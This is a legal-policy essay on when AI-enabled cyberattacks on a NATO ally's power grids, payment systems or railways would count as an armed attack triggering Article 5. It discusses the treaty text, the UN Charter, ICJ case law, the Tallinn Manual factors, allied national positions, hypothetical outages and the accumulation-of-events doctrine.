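# When AI-enabled attacks on allied infrastructure should trigger a collective response

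## What allies have promised and the legal terms they use

The North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) is a military alliance of 32 countries in North America and Europe. Since its twelve founding countries signed the North Atlantic Treaty in 1949, its members have promised to treat an armed attack on one of them as an attack on all. The founders were thinking of invasion and bombing. Since 2014 NATO's leaders have stated that a cyberattack could also trigger the promise, but they have never stated the threshold, which is the combination of harm, evidence and circumstances at which an alliance would act together in a given way.

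Suppose attackers use AI systems to break into a grid operator's control network in one member state, and several million people lose power in January. No troops have crossed a border, but the government asks for help, and the other 31 allies have to decide whether their promise covers the attack and, if so, what it requires them to do.

In an AI-enabled attack, AI systems carry out or speed up a substantial part of the work, with or without much human direction. In an attack on a power grid, for example, AI might search the operator's software for flaws, write code to exploit them and find out which commands open the circuit breakers. Using a chatbot only to tidy up a fraudulent email does not count. Some of these attacks rely on AI agents, which use software tools to pursue a goal over many steps without a person approving each one. Rain Liivoja, a law professor at the University of Queensland,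 wrote in the Lieber Institute's *CyCon Comes of (AI) Age* (2026) that AI has already made cyber operations faster and more autonomous.

Critical infrastructure means systems such as power, water, transport, health care, communications and payments, whose failure would seriously harm a society. Ownership makes no difference, so a private grid company qualifies. The treaty does not use the term "critical infrastructure", and an attack on such a system may still fall well short of an armed attack.

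### The North Atlantic Treaty

The lightest of the relevant commitments is in Article 4 of NATO's *North Atlantic Treaty*, which requires the allies to consult when, "in the opinion of any of them", an ally's territory, independence or security is under threat. A single government can start the discussion without showing that it was attacked. The country with the blackout could call for consultations on the first morning, before anyone knew who was responsible. Madeline Sawyer's *NATO's Article 5 Explained*, from the Belfer Center, lists nine such consultations, none of them about a cyberattack. They run from Turkey's request over the Iraq War in 2003 to the requests of Poland and Estonia in September 2025, after Russian drones and fighter jets entered their airspace.

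Article 5 contains the promise of collective defence. An armed attack on any ally in Europe or North America "shall be considered an attack against them all". Each ally must then help the victim with "such action as it deems necessary", which may include armed force, until the area is secure again. The duty to assist is binding, but each government chooses how. After the attack on the grid, one ally might send engineers and spare transformers, another might expel diplomats, and a third might prepare a military strike, and each could claim to have met its duty.

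The United States wanted this latitude from the start. *NATO's Response to Aggression*, an article from the Washington think tank CEPA, attributes the careful wording to American concern that aggressive European action could drag the country into a war. Warren Austin, the American ambassador to the United Nations, described each party's freedom to choose in the same way in an April 1949 speech, reproduced in *Foundations of the Alliance and NATO*. Article 11 gives governments further room because they carry out the treaty according to their "respective constitutional processes", which in some countries means a vote in parliament before troops move.

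Article 6 defines the geographic area covered, which includes the territory of the allies in Europe and North America, the territory of Turkey, and islands under an ally's jurisdiction in the North Atlantic area north of the Tropic of Cancer. It also covers allied forces, ships and aircraft in or over those places and the Mediterranean. A power station in Poland or Canada is plainly inside the area, but Guam, a US territory in the Pacific with large military bases, is outside it. Article 6 does not mention satellites or data that an ally keeps on servers abroad, so the loss of either would raise a question about location that a blackout at home would not.

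The allies have invoked Article 5 once, after the attacks of 11 September 2001 on the United States. According to the Belfer Center, they agreed on 12 September that Article 5 would apply if the attack turned out to have come from abroad, and confirmed on 2 October, after briefings on the investigation, that it applied. The attackers were terrorists using hijacked airliners, which, like malicious code, are not conventional weapons, but the allies did not treat that as an obstacle. They did wait for evidence of where the attack came from, even though the victim was the United States. The precedent is a poor guide to borderline cases because nearly 3,000 people had died, so no ally had to ask whether the harm was grave enough.

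### Unlawful act, use of force and armed attack

The drafters took the phrase "armed attack" from the Charter of the United Nations, and the treaty does not define it. Article 2(4) of the Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against one another. As an exception to this ban, Article 51 preserves the right of individual or collective self-defence if an armed attack occurs, until the Security Council has taken the measures needed to maintain international peace. A state under armed attack may therefore use force in return, and other states may come to its aid.

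The UN Charter limits what NATO members can agree to do. Article 7 of the North Atlantic Treaty leaves their rights and obligations under the Charter unchanged. If the allies bombed a country in response to something less than an armed attack, they would violate Article 2(4) of the Charter, even if all 32 governments had agreed to it. Help that involves no force, such as lending generators, does not require an armed attack to justify it.

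International lawyers usually sort hostile acts by states into three levels.

| Level | What it covers | What the injured state may do |
|---|---|---|
| Unlawful act | Any breach of a duty owed to another state, for example coercive interference in an election | Retorsion (unfriendly but lawful steps, such as expelling diplomats) and countermeasures (steps without force that would be unlawful if they did not answer another state's unlawful act) |
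| Use of force | What Article 2(4) forbids | The same, on the majority view |
| Armed attack | The gravest form of the use of force | All of these, and self-defence, alone or with allies, including armed force |

On the majority view, a state may suffer an unlawful use of force and still have no right to respond with force. The test for whether an operation belongs in the second or third row is its scale and effects, meaning how large the attack was and what harm it did, regardless of the means used.

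Agnes Kasper and Karine Veersalu examined how far the allies share this scheme in a 2026 paper for the NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE), a research and training centre in Tallinn. According to ComplexDiscovery's *NATO allies converge on the law of cyber operations*, they found that allied governments all judge a cyber operation by its effects. The governments consider it a use of force when its consequences are comparable to those of conventional force, and damage to critical infrastructure is one of their most common examples. Many would also weigh severe non-physical harm, including economic harm.

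Allies still disagree about two legal thresholds. At the lower one, most allies hold that a cyber operation can be unlawful simply because it violates another state's sovereignty, while the United Kingdom treats sovereignty as a guiding principle that a state cannot breach as such. The higher threshold, between a use of force and an armed attack, matters more for Article 5. The United States does not distinguish a use of force from an armed attack, as Richard Visek, then acting legal adviser at the State Department, acknowledged in a lecture in April 2024. If an attack wrecked a substation, American lawyers could therefore find a right of self-defence where lawyers from most other allies would find only a use of force.

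The word "attack" has a separate meaning in the law of armed conflict, the rules on how to fight once a war is under way. This meaning determines, for instance, when soldiers must take precautions to spare civilians. Liivoja writes in the Lieber Institute article that experts and governments still disagree on whether an operation that disables a system without physically damaging it is an attack in this sense. Resolving that disagreement would not determine whether the same operation was an armed attack under the Charter.

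### What NATO has declared about cyberattacks

NATO's leaders first tied cyberattacks to Article 5 in the *Wales Summit Declaration* of September 2014. They wrote that the impact of such attacks could be "as harmful to modern societies as a conventional attack", and affirmed that cyber defence is part of collective defence. They left the North Atlantic Council, NATO's highest decision-making body, to decide "on a case-by-case basis" whether to invoke Article 5. Every member must agree to the Council's decisions. The leaders also recognised that international law, including the UN Charter, applies in cyberspace.

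The leaders said in that paragraph that cyberattacks can reach a threshold, but they did not define it. Sorin Ducaru, a senior NATO official, explained why in Breaking Defense's *NATO hews to strategic ambiguity on cyber deterrence* (2014): "Article 5 was never designed to be triggered by a certain threshold." Governments were meant to invoke it politically, in a specific context. The same declaration says that NATO's fundamental responsibility is to defend its own networks, and that each ally is responsible for protecting national ones. A power grid is a national responsibility, so the alliance's first contribution after an attack would be to assist a government already dealing with it.

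At the Warsaw summit in July 2016, NATO leaders recognised cyberspace as a domain of operations and committed the alliance to defending itself there as well as it does on land, at sea and in the air. NATO (2016) presented this alongside the decision to station four battalions in Poland and the Baltic states. The change concerned military organisation and planning. In the communiqué's cyber paragraph, quoted at the time by Security Affairs, the leaders again compared cyber attacks with conventional attacks and reaffirmed that NATO's mandate is defensive.

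In the *Brussels Summit Communiqué* (June 2021), NATO leaders recognised that the impact of "significant malicious cumulative cyber activities" might, in certain circumstances, amount to an armed attack. A series of smaller intrusions into power companies, none grave enough alone, might therefore qualify, whereas a reader could previously assume that the Council would look for one very large event. The leaders added that NATO's response "need not be restricted to the cyber domain", which leaves room for sanctions or military force in response to a cyberattack. They gave no figure or example to define the threshold. David van Weel, the NATO official who presented the policy, told the Christian Science Monitor that "there is no set bar" and that the lack of one would itself deter attackers, a stance known as deliberate ambiguity.

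Some lawyers doubt that the allies were free to go this far. Kumar, Brown and colleagues write in *NATO Self-Defense* that the 2021 statement arguably gives "armed attack" a broader meaning than it has in international law. They also report a concern that NATO could combine any number of minor incidents until they looked like a war. The objection is strong if the response is military, because the allies cannot expand their rights under the Charter by issuing a communiqué, but it is much weaker if they only mean to help a victim repair its networks.

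A year later, in Madrid, the allies moved the idea from a communiqué into NATO's *2022 Strategic Concept* (2022), which sets out the alliance's purposes and main tasks. It states that hostile cyber activities, whether "a single or cumulative set", could amount to an armed attack, and that the Council could respond by invoking Article 5. It drops the 2021 qualifiers "significant" and "in certain circumstances". The wording on hybrid operations, which combine tools such as cyberattacks, sabotage and disinformation, also became firmer. In 2021 the leaders wrote that the Council could invoke Article 5 over hybrid warfare "as in the case of an armed attack", which only likened the two. The 2022 text states that hybrid operations could reach the level of armed attack. The clauses on cyber and hybrid operations both still use "could", so the Council may also decline to invoke Article 5.

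In July 2025 NATO (2025) said the allies were united in their determination to "counter, constrain, and contest" Russian malicious cyber activities. The next summit text that bears on both Article 5 and AI is the short declaration NATO leaders issued in Ankara on 8 July 2026. The leaders reaffirmed their commitment to Article 5, described cyber assets as a complement to NATO's nuclear, conventional and missile defence forces, and mentioned hybrid threats as part of the security environment. They also announced that the alliance is "adopting powerful AI models".

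The Ankara text does not address when a cyberattack could lead to Article 5, nor does it address cumulative activity. It mentions AI only as something the allies themselves will use. The leaders did not revoke or replace the 2022 Strategic Concept, so its position still applies and remains NATO's fullest statement on the subject. It predates the AI-enabled attacks of 2025 and 2026, and none of the clauses from 2014, 2021 or 2022 that connect cyberattacks with Article 5 mentions AI. Those clauses refer to impact and level of harm, so they apply to an AI-enabled attack on a grid in the same way as to any other.

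### The Tallinn Manual and the positions of states

Government lawyers often turn to CCDCOE's *Tallinn Manual* for more detail than NATO's leaders have given. It sets out rules, with commentary, on how existing international law applies to cyber operations. The first edition, from 2013, covered the most severe operations: those that amount to a use of force, give rise to a right of self-defence or take place in war. The second edition, from 2017, added the more common incidents that fall below those levels. Nineteen experts in international law wrote it under the direction of Michael Schmitt of the US Naval War College and the University of Exeter.

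The Tallinn Manual is not legally binding. States make international law through treaties and through practice that they accept as law, and the experts who wrote the Manual were not negotiating for states. It represents only its authors' views, not those of NATO or the CCDCOE, although the centre led the drafting and its name leads many readers to assume otherwise. Similar unofficial manuals cover naval and air warfare, and the Lieber Institute's *The Status and Influence of Expert Manuals* describes their authors as usually acting in a personal capacity. One minister could cite the Manual in the Council as a careful reading of the law, and another could reject that reading without breaking any obligation.

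In 2021 the CCDCOE began a five-year project to produce a third edition of the Tallinn Manual. Schmitt, who is again the director, told the University of Reading that states were now taking their own positions on how the law governs cyber activities. The CCDCOE invited experts around the world to propose changes to the rules that reflect this practice. Contributions were still coming in 2025, when the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice announced that two of its scholars had contributed on the peaceful settlement of disputes. In mid-November 2026 the CCDCOE listed no third edition among its recent publications, so lawyers still work from the 2017 text.

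The national positions that Schmitt mentioned carry more legal weight than the Manual. Liivoja, writing about the law of armed conflict, treats published positions as at least an aid to interpreting treaties and as evidence of what states believe the law to be. Khotcholava (2026), in *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices*, counts only 37 states worldwide that have published one. NATO members are ahead of the rest. ComplexDiscovery reports that Kasper and Veersalu count 17 allies with their own positions and ten more covered only by a declaration that the European Union adopted in November 2024. They think it is time for a common NATO position, but caution that an ally's silence on a point does not signal agreement. The other five allies, Albania, Iceland, Montenegro, North Macedonia and Turkey, have published nothing, and the Council could not invoke Article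 5 over a blackout without the consent of all five.

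## How much harm makes a cyberattack an armed attack

The scale and effects test, which allied governments apply to cyberattacks, comes from a case Nicaragua brought against the United States in 1984 in the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court. Nicaragua sued over US support for the contras, rebels fighting the Nicaraguan government. The United States argued that it was helping to defend El Salvador, where other rebels were receiving weapons from Nicaragua. That argument could succeed only if El Salvador had suffered an armed attack, so the judges had to decide what counted as one.

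In Nicaragua v. United States, decided in June 1986, the International Court of Justice held that only "the most grave forms of the use of force" are armed attacks (paragraph 191). A state that sends armed bands across a border commits an armed attack if the operation's scale and effects would have made it one, rather than "a mere frontier incident", had regular troops carried it out (paragraph 195). The court held that giving rebels weapons or logistical support was not an armed attack, and it rejected the American claim of collective self-defence.

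The judges also ruled on acts at the two lower levels. They found that the United States had intervened unlawfully in Nicaragua's affairs by funding the contras, and that arming and training them was a use of force but funding them was not. A state can therefore use force in the legal sense without firing a shot, and on the Court's reasoning the victim would still have no right to respond with force.

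Under the judgment, an operation by armed bands is an armed attack if it would have been one had regular troops carried it out. The judgment sets no minimum number of casualties or level of damage. Lawyers make a similar comparison for a cyberattack, asking whether it would be an armed attack if a bomb or missile had caused the same harm. The Court gave them a basis for this in 1996, when it advised that the UN Charter's rules on force apply "regardless of the weapons employed".

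A cyberattack is easy to compare to a bombing when it causes the same kind of damage. The Congressional Research Service's *Use of Force in Cyberspace* (2023) lists the examples that Harold Koh, then the State Department's legal adviser, gave in 2012: a meltdown at a nuclear plant, a flood from an opened dam, and plane crashes after interference with air traffic control. The comparison is much harder when the harm has no obvious counterpart in bombing. If attackers encrypt a bank's records, the building and staff are unharmed, but the customers cannot buy food.

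### The Tallinn rules and the eight factors

*Tallinn Manual 2.0*, the 2017 edition, renumbered the rules, and the test now appears in Rules 69 and 71. Rule 69 classes a cyber operation as a use of force if a non-cyber operation of similar scale and effects would be one. Under Rule 71, scale and effects also determine whether the operation is an armed attack. The Court had used the test only to identify armed attacks, but the Tallinn experts extended it to the use of force. Lawyers now apply the same test at both levels and require graver harm for an armed attack, though no one has settled how much graver it must be.

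*Cyberspace and the Jus ad Bellum* (Schmitt and Pakkam, 2024) reviewed the positions that states had published and found none that objected to the test. Schmitt directed both editions of the Manual, so he was assessing how governments had received his own work, but the passages the article quotes from Germany, Norway, the Netherlands and others support the finding.

Lawyers broadly agree about the most and least harmful cyberattacks. CCDCOE's online toolkit page *Self-defence* says that operations are undoubtedly armed attacks if they kill or seriously injure a number of people, or cause significant damage to property. The Tallinn experts did not count spying, data theft or brief interruptions of non-essential services as armed attacks. For operations in between, they listed eight factors under Rule 69 that governments would probably weigh.

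| Factor | How lawyers apply it |
|---|---|
| Severity | Physical harm to people or property is enough alone, unless it is trivial. Mere inconvenience is never enough. Between the two, lawyers look at how widespread, long and intense the harm was. |
| Immediacy | Harm within minutes counts for more than harm that builds up over months, because the victim has no time to negotiate or protect itself. |
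| Directness | The fewer the steps between the operation and the harm, the stronger the case. Malware that opens circuit breakers cuts the power directly, while a fall in foreign investment after a series of intrusions has many causes. |
| Invasiveness | Breaking into a well-protected control network weighs more than flooding a public website with traffic. |
| Measurability | Deaths, hours without power and ruined transformers make a stronger case than a loss of public confidence, which is hard to quantify. |
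| Military character | A link to military operations, such as a blackout timed to delay troop movements, makes a finding of force more likely. |
| State involvement | An operation by a state's own armed forces or intelligence service weighs more than one in which its role was marginal. |
| Presumptive legality | International law generally permits what it does not forbid, including propaganda, espionage and economic pressure. An operation that resembles these is less likely to count as force. |

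Schmitt had proposed an early version of the list in a 1998–99 article, as a forecast of what states would consider. The factors are still not law, and the Dutch government, which endorses them, calls them "not binding legal criteria". Schmitt and Pakkam explain that only severity can decide a case alone and that lawyers weigh the other factors together. A deeply invasive operation that briefly takes a service offline would probably not count as force, but one that crippled a national economy might, even though economic sanctions are presumptively lawful.

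The list is also open-ended. The experts mentioned the attacker's record, the political climate and the nature of the target as further considerations, and governments choose among the factors as they like. Denmark names all eight, while Germany names severity, immediacy and degree of intrusion, and adds how well organised and coordinated the operation was. Two allied legal advisers could therefore both follow the Manual and still emphasise different facts about the same blackout.

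The experts proposed the factors for identifying a use of force and did not say whether they also help to identify an armed attack. Norway and the United States use their lists of factors for both purposes, as does NATO's 2020 doctrine for cyberspace operations, which Schmitt and Pakkam quote. The doctrine's list includes interference with critical infrastructure and whether the effects are reversible. Reversibility is not one of the Manual's eight factors, and it could count against treating a power cut as an armed attack, since engineers can often switch an undamaged grid back on. The doctrine guides military staff but does not bind the Council when it considers Article 5.

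### Lost function without physical damage

Most of the examples governments give are catastrophes, such as colliding trains, crashing aircraft and failing reactors. But Kumar and colleagues point out that cyber operations can cut electricity and communications without damaging any equipment, and Schmitt and Pakkam consider loss of function a likelier result of a hostile operation than physical damage. The most important dispute for critical infrastructure is therefore whether loss of function can make a cyberattack an armed attack.

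Italy has published the main argument for counting disruption that causes no physical damage. Modern societies rely so heavily on computers that a state can now interrupt essential services without breaking anything. A family loses its heating whether attackers bomb the substation or open its breakers remotely. If the law judges an attack by its effects rather than its means, it is hard to see why physical damage to the substation should determine whether the attack counts as an armed attack.

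One argument against counting lost function as an armed attack is that the loss is often temporary. Finland argues that any reading of the rules should serve the Charter's purpose of preventing armed escalation, and a lower threshold would allow a state to answer a repairable outage with missiles. State practice also offers little support for the wider reading. According to CCDCOE's *Use of force*, as of 2022 no victim of a non-destructive operation against critical infrastructure had called it a use of force, let alone an armed attack.

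Six allies have published positions that bear on both lost function and economic harm.

| Ally | Lost function without physical damage | Economic harm alone |
|---|---|---|
| France (2019) | Can be an armed attack if critical infrastructure fails with significant consequences, but probably not if the effects are limited or reversible | Can be an armed attack if the damage is considerable |
| Norway (2021) | May be an armed attack if the operation severely disables critical infrastructure | May be a use of force; no stated view on armed attack |
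| Netherlands (2019) | No international consensus that it can be an armed attack | May be a use of force; no consensus on armed attack |
| Denmark (2023) | Gives only death, serious injury and significant physical damage as examples of an armed attack | May be a use of force if the financial system malfunctions and the damage is significant |
| Germany (2021) | Names physical destruction, injury, death and serious territorial incursions as relevant to an armed attack | Not among the factors it names for an armed attack |
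| Finland (2020) | Requires death, injury or substantial material damage | An open question that "merits further consideration" |

Some states' positions are unclear. Italy, for example, lists disruption of critical infrastructure among the results that can make an operation an armed attack. Yet when it discusses the use of force, which is a lower threshold, it says that whether loss of function alone qualifies is controversial. Every armed attack is also a use of force, so the two passages are hard to reconcile.

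Schmitt and Pakkam cite ten states, including France, Italy, Germany, Canada and Estonia, as examples of governments that treat lost function as a kind of damage. The list seems broad, since it includes Switzerland, whose statement on self-defence refers to death, serious injury and extensive material damage, and Germany, whose passage on armed attack mentions physical destruction but not lost function. Poland, which is not on the list, refers to death, injury and damage to property of significant value.

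The Tallinn experts could not agree either. Some held that an operation against critical infrastructure is an armed attack if its effects are severe, even if it destroys nothing, while others required physical harm. As a compromise, Terry Gill and Kinga Tibori-Szabó, whom Schmitt and Pakkam quote, would count an operation without immediate physical harm as an armed attack if it stops a state from performing essential functions for a prolonged period, the victim cannot easily reverse it, and a state or organised armed group is responsible. This test would exclude most short outages but would cover a grid that stayed down for weeks. Singapore, which is not in NATO, has taken a similar position and gives a "sustained and long-term outage" of critical infrastructure as its example.

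### Economic harm alone

Lawyers have more reason to doubt that financial loss from a cyberattack can amount to an armed attack. The states that drafted the UN Charter in 1945 considered extending its ban on force to economic coercion but decided against it. Governments have since imposed trade embargoes and asset freezes that cost their targets a great deal, and the usual view is that these are not uses of force. If a large enough financial loss counted as an armed attack, a government under heavy sanctions could claim a right to respond with military force.

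Supporters of a wider view can answer that sanctions and sabotage are different acts, since a state that imposes sanctions refuses to trade or withholds assets under its control, while a state that wrecks another country's payment system breaks into it. That difference is real, but it is a difference in means, which are not supposed to matter under the scale and effects test. Lawyers can still take the means into account by considering directness, invasiveness and presumptive legality, but doing so makes the result less predictable.

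Only France has stated plainly that economic harm can be enough to make a cyberattack an armed attack. Its armed forces ministry wrote in 2019 that a cyberattack could qualify if it caused "considerable physical or economic damage". The ministry's example is narrower. It describes a failure of critical infrastructure that has significant consequences, or that could paralyse much of the country's activity, cause technological or ecological disasters and claim many victims. The ministry then compares the effects to those of conventional weapons. A French official could cite the passage after a purely financial attack, but it fits a broader national disaster better.

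Norway, the Netherlands and Denmark accept only that economic harm may amount to a use of force. On the majority view, that classification would make the operation a more serious breach of international law but would not give the allies a right to respond militarily. Schmitt and Pakkam report, based on conversations with officials, that other governments share France's concern about a devastating attack on the economy but have not publicly adopted its position. Yoram Dinstein, an Israeli authority on the law of war, doubted that purely financial losses could justify self-defence, but thought the case for it would be clearer if a country's whole economic infrastructure were close to collapse.

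### The American view and Stuxnet

The United States does not accept the Court's distinction between grave and less grave force. Koh stressed in 2012 that any forceful response must still be necessary and proportionate, so a minor attack would justify only a limited reply. Schmitt and Pakkam found no other state that had publicly rejected the distinction for cyber operations and called the American position an outlier.

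The argument for allowing force in response to small attacks is that an aggressor could otherwise keep each attack just below the threshold. The argument against it is that border clashes and acts of sabotage are common, and a right to answer each with force would turn more of them into wars. The requirement of proportionality reduces this danger but does not remove it, because the victim makes the first judgment about what is proportionate.

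The United States requires less harm but does not clearly count more kinds of harm. In 2021 it told a UN expert group that cyber activities would likely be a use of force or armed attack if they "proximately result in death, injury, or significant destruction", or imminently threaten to. French lawyers might therefore be more willing than American ones to call a cyberattack an armed attack if it caused a banking failure but no physical damage.

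Stuxnet shows that the amount of harm can matter even when the damage is physical. The malware, discovered in 2010, destroyed centrifuges that Iran was using to enrich uranium. Schmitt told The Washington Times (2013) that the Tallinn experts unanimously considered it an act of force, but they disagreed on whether its effects were severe enough for an armed attack. Some lawyers can argue that they were, because Stuxnet destroyed equipment at a strategic site, which would otherwise have taken a bomb or a saboteur. Others can reply that nobody died, the damage was confined to a single programme and Iran could replace the machines.

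The United States holds that an unlawful use of force can be enough to trigger the right of self-defence. Press reports have attributed Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, so on the American view Iran could have had a right of self-defence against the United States. Iran did not claim that right. France noted in 2019 that no state had yet classified a cyberattack against itself as an armed attack.

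### Three outages under the test

The following cases, all set in one imagined country, illustrate the disagreements. In each, a foreign state carried out the operation and the allies can prove it.

In the first case, malware opens circuit breakers across one region on a weekday evening, and half a million people lose power for two hours. Engineers restore it by hand, nothing is broken and nobody is hurt. Several of the eight factors suggest a use of force, because the harm is immediate and direct, the intrusion is deep, and a state is responsible. But the low severity of the harm would outweigh them. Lawyers from every ally, including the United States, would almost certainly agree that this was not an armed attack.

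CCDCOE's *Scenario 03* supports that answer with a more severe case, in which a foreign intelligence service cuts power to tens of thousands of households, many of them for days, causing economic losses but no physical damage or injury. The analysis concludes that the lack of destruction "strongly militates against" an armed attack and that it is doubtful the operation was even a use of force. It suggests that the victim state's lawyers look instead at whether the attacker was trying to coerce the government or had violated the state's sovereignty. Some of the Tallinn experts would have been more open to calling a long blackout an armed attack, but two hours would be too short for them as well.

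The answer could change if the malware also burned out several large transformers, even if operators rerouted supplies and restored power just as quickly. The case would resemble Stuxnet, which also physically damaged equipment. Most lawyers would call it a use of force. American lawyers could conclude that it created a right of self-defence, while other lawyers would argue about whether the damage was grave enough to make it an armed attack.

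In the second case, the malware keeps the same region without power for three days in January. Sixty people die, some of cold, some of carbon monoxide poisoning from improvised heaters, and some in hospitals whose generators run out of fuel. The grid equipment is undamaged, but that hardly matters here because the operation has killed people. Few governments would call an air raid on a substation a minor incident if it led to the same deaths. Most allied lawyers would probably conclude that the operation was an armed attack.

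A cautious lawyer could still question the chain of events, because none of the victims died from the malware itself and a hospital that failed to store enough fuel bears some of the blame. Germany's position helps the attacked state because it counts deaths "including as an indirect effect", and New Zealand, another US ally, considers the consequences an attacker could reasonably have expected. Deaths from cold are a foreseeable result of cutting off heat in January. The American word "proximately" leaves more room for argument about the hospital patients.

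The number of deaths would also matter, but no government has published a minimum, and Finland considers it impossible to set a precise one. Many lawyers would consider sixty deaths enough for an armed attack, but two might not be enough. Doctors can identify carbon monoxide poisoning within days, but a full count could take weeks because statisticians would have to estimate how many of the frail people who died would otherwise have survived the winter.

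Agreement would be weaker before anyone had died. In the Lieber Institute's *The “Aggregated” Accumulation of Events Doctrine* (2026), Brigadier-General Paul Ducheine of the NATO Defense College imagines a similar emergency. Power and district heating fail in Stockholm in an early winter, some two million residents and companies turn to emergency supplies, and the government forecasts multiple casualties. Ducheine judges that this would probably not be an armed attack by itself, but might be one when combined with other attacks. The United Kingdom, by contrast, says anticipated deaths may count as well as actual ones. Council members could therefore disagree on the first evening of the blackout, even if most of them would find the case clear by the fourth day.

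In the third case, the power stays on but card payments and bank transfers fail across the country for five days. The attackers have scrambled the banks' data, which technicians restore from backups. The attack damages no equipment and kills nobody. Shops lose sales, but customers make some of those purchases the following week, so the cost is uncertain.

Lawyers would disagree about whether the operation was a use of force. A Norwegian adviser could say it was, because Norway's position mentions sabotage of the banking system, and Dutch and Danish advisers could agree if the losses were large enough. Far fewer lawyers would call it an armed attack. Poland's published examples of an armed attack would not cover the outage. France has left itself room to call the operation one, but five days of disruption followed by a full recovery would be a weak case even under the French text. Kumar and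 colleagues add that an attack that cripples one ally's financial system may not seem as severe to the others.

A longer outage would strengthen the victim state's case mainly by causing harm beyond financial loss. If pharmacies could not restock insulin and hospitals could not pay their suppliers, patients might die, and the state's lawyers could base their argument on those deaths instead of the money lost.

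## When many small attacks count as one

Under the accumulation of events doctrine, the victim of a series of linked attacks may treat them as a single attack. Suppose attackers cut power to one region after another, twelve times in a single winter, and five people die each time. Lawyers might well doubt that any one of the blackouts was an armed attack. But together they would kill sixty people, as many as the three-day blackout in January, which most allied lawyers would probably call an armed attack.

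Lawyers also call the doctrine *Nadelstichtaktik*, German for needle-prick tactics, and governments relied on it long before cyberattacks. In the 1970s Israel bombed Palestine Liberation Organization bases in Lebanon and argued it was answering a whole campaign of small attacks. *Deterring the Next Invasion* (McLaughlin, 2023) reports that the UN Security Council refused to add those attacks together and judged the bombing unlawful.

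In October and November 2023, the United States justified air strikes on Iranian-linked sites in Syria as a response to "a series of attacks" on its personnel. Angela Morello's *Low-Intensity Cyber Operations and Regulation of the Resort to Force* (Lieber Institute, 2024) finds the emphasis on repetition noteworthy. The United States hardly needed to rely on repetition, given its lower threshold for self-defence.

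### Three judgments that left the question open

The International Court of Justice has considered in three cases the idea that several small attacks can together count as one armed attack, and has neither adopted nor rejected it. In *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986), the judgment behind the scale and effects test, the court considered incursions from Nicaragua into Honduras and Costa Rica between 1982 and 1984 (paragraph 231). The judges held Nicaragua responsible for the incursions but knew too little about the circumstances and motives to decide whether they amounted, "singly or collectively", to an armed attack. They rejected the American claim of collective self-defence on other grounds. For example, neither Honduras nor Costa Rica had mentioned asking the United States for help.

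The Oil Platforms case arose from American attacks on Iranian platforms in the Persian Gulf. On 16 October 1987 a missile struck the Sea Isle City, a US-flagged tanker, and injured six of its crew. US forces attacked the platforms three days later. To justify its response, the United States also cited gunfire at its helicopters, an Iranian vessel that it accused of laying mines, and two ships that had hit mines.

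The ICJ (2003) found that the United States had not proved that Iran fired the missile. In paragraph 64, the judges assumed for the sake of argument that Iran was responsible for all the incidents, and still concluded that they were not an armed attack "even taken cumulatively". One of the mined ships did not fly the American flag, and nothing showed that Iran had aimed the missile or the mines specifically at the United States. Size alone does not explain the result, because the same judges thought that mining a single warship might be an armed attack (*The Notion of ‘Armed Attack’ in the Nicaragua Judgment*, 2012).

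Uganda sent troops deep into the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 1998 and claimed to be defending itself against rebels based there. In the Armed Activities case, the ICJ (2005) accepted that the rebels had carried out five attacks in Uganda in less than two months. In the worst, they killed 33 students at a technical school and abducted 106. The judges wrote in paragraph 146 that even if the series was "cumulative in character", Congo's government was not responsible for it. The court did not decide whether a state may use force against large-scale attacks by irregular forces acting alone.

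The judges in these rulings were willing to look at each series of acts as a whole, which helps supporters of the doctrine, but no state has yet won a case with it. McLaughlin, a lawyer who used to advise US Cyber Command, therefore goes too far in concluding from such rulings that a general rule on adding up connected acts now exists.

McLaughlin also relies on the UN's articles on state responsibility, under which a state can breach an obligation through a series of acts "defined in aggregate as wrongful". The articles help only if an armed attack under Article 51 of the UN Charter can also be defined in aggregate, which is the point in dispute.

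### What must link the attacks

Supporters of the doctrine agree most firmly that the attacks must have a common source. *Tallinn Manual 2.0* would add smaller operations together if convincing evidence showed that the same originator, or several acting in concert, had carried them out. France and Singapore set the same condition in the national positions that CCDCOE has collected. Singapore would also combine cyberattacks with physical ones, even if none of them reached the threshold alone.

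Defense One (2021) counts the United Kingdom as another supporter, but the British statement it quotes is weaker. The statement describes a pattern of short-lived operations that might together be "an internationally wrongful act justifying a response", which need not be an armed attack. NATO's 2021 wording on cumulative activity goes further because it refers directly to armed attack.

The attacks also need a common purpose and some connection in time. A handbook edited by Terry Gill and Dieter Fleck, which Ducheine quotes in his Lieber Institute article, describes smaller "armed incidents" that all aim to destabilise a state or extract political concessions from it. McLaughlin requires attacks to be related in time and cause.

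Lawyers disagree more about which operations can be counted together. Morello observes that in conflicts fought with conventional weapons, states use the doctrine to treat several smaller uses of force as one armed attack. She argues that in cyberspace they also use it to count operations that would not traditionally have been considered uses of force. McLaughlin accepts this if the combined consequences are grave enough. The handbook's reference to armed incidents suggests a narrower rule, under which the allies would have a stronger case for adding up twelve lethal blackouts than a hundred thefts of data.

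Some kinds of harm are also easier to add up than others. Deaths and wrecked transformers can be totaled across attacks, but twelve two-hour outages in twelve regions do not leave any family without heating for a day. France asks whether the accumulated effects reach "a sufficient threshold of gravity" but does not explain how to add them up.

The doctrine is particularly difficult for alliances. Christine Gray, a scholar of the law on force, argues that the ICJ separated armed attacks from frontier incidents to limit the involvement of third states. Rosalyn Higgins, who later became the Court's president, questioned whether a state facing "incessant low-level irregular military activity" had to decide if that activity equalled an attack by a foreign army. Her objection is most persuasive when a state defends itself alone. The concern about third states applies directly to NATO, where up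 to 31 other countries could join the fighting.

### Ducheine's scenario for December 2031

Ducheine imagines three emergencies that begin on 7 December 2031, including a power failure in Stockholm. He uses them to ask whether the North Atlantic Council could invoke Article 5 over a set of attacks that would probably not qualify individually.

One emergency starts when malware in a compromised update to Apple's phone software disables two payment services that 37 per cent of Europeans use. Many people blame the European Union, which has recently fined Apple, and agitators spread the anger with masses of AI-generated posts. Riots break out in London, Rome, Paris and other cities, and within 48 hours crowds have looted and burned hundreds of shops and EU offices.

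At the same time, ransomware exploits a previously unknown flaw to shut down the safety system of a fictional European railway company. Rescuers need two days to evacuate hundreds of stranded passengers. One high-speed train keeps running and hits another, killing several people.

Soon after the power fails in Stockholm, the cable link that should have supplied backup electricity from Denmark fails too, and Jutland goes dark.

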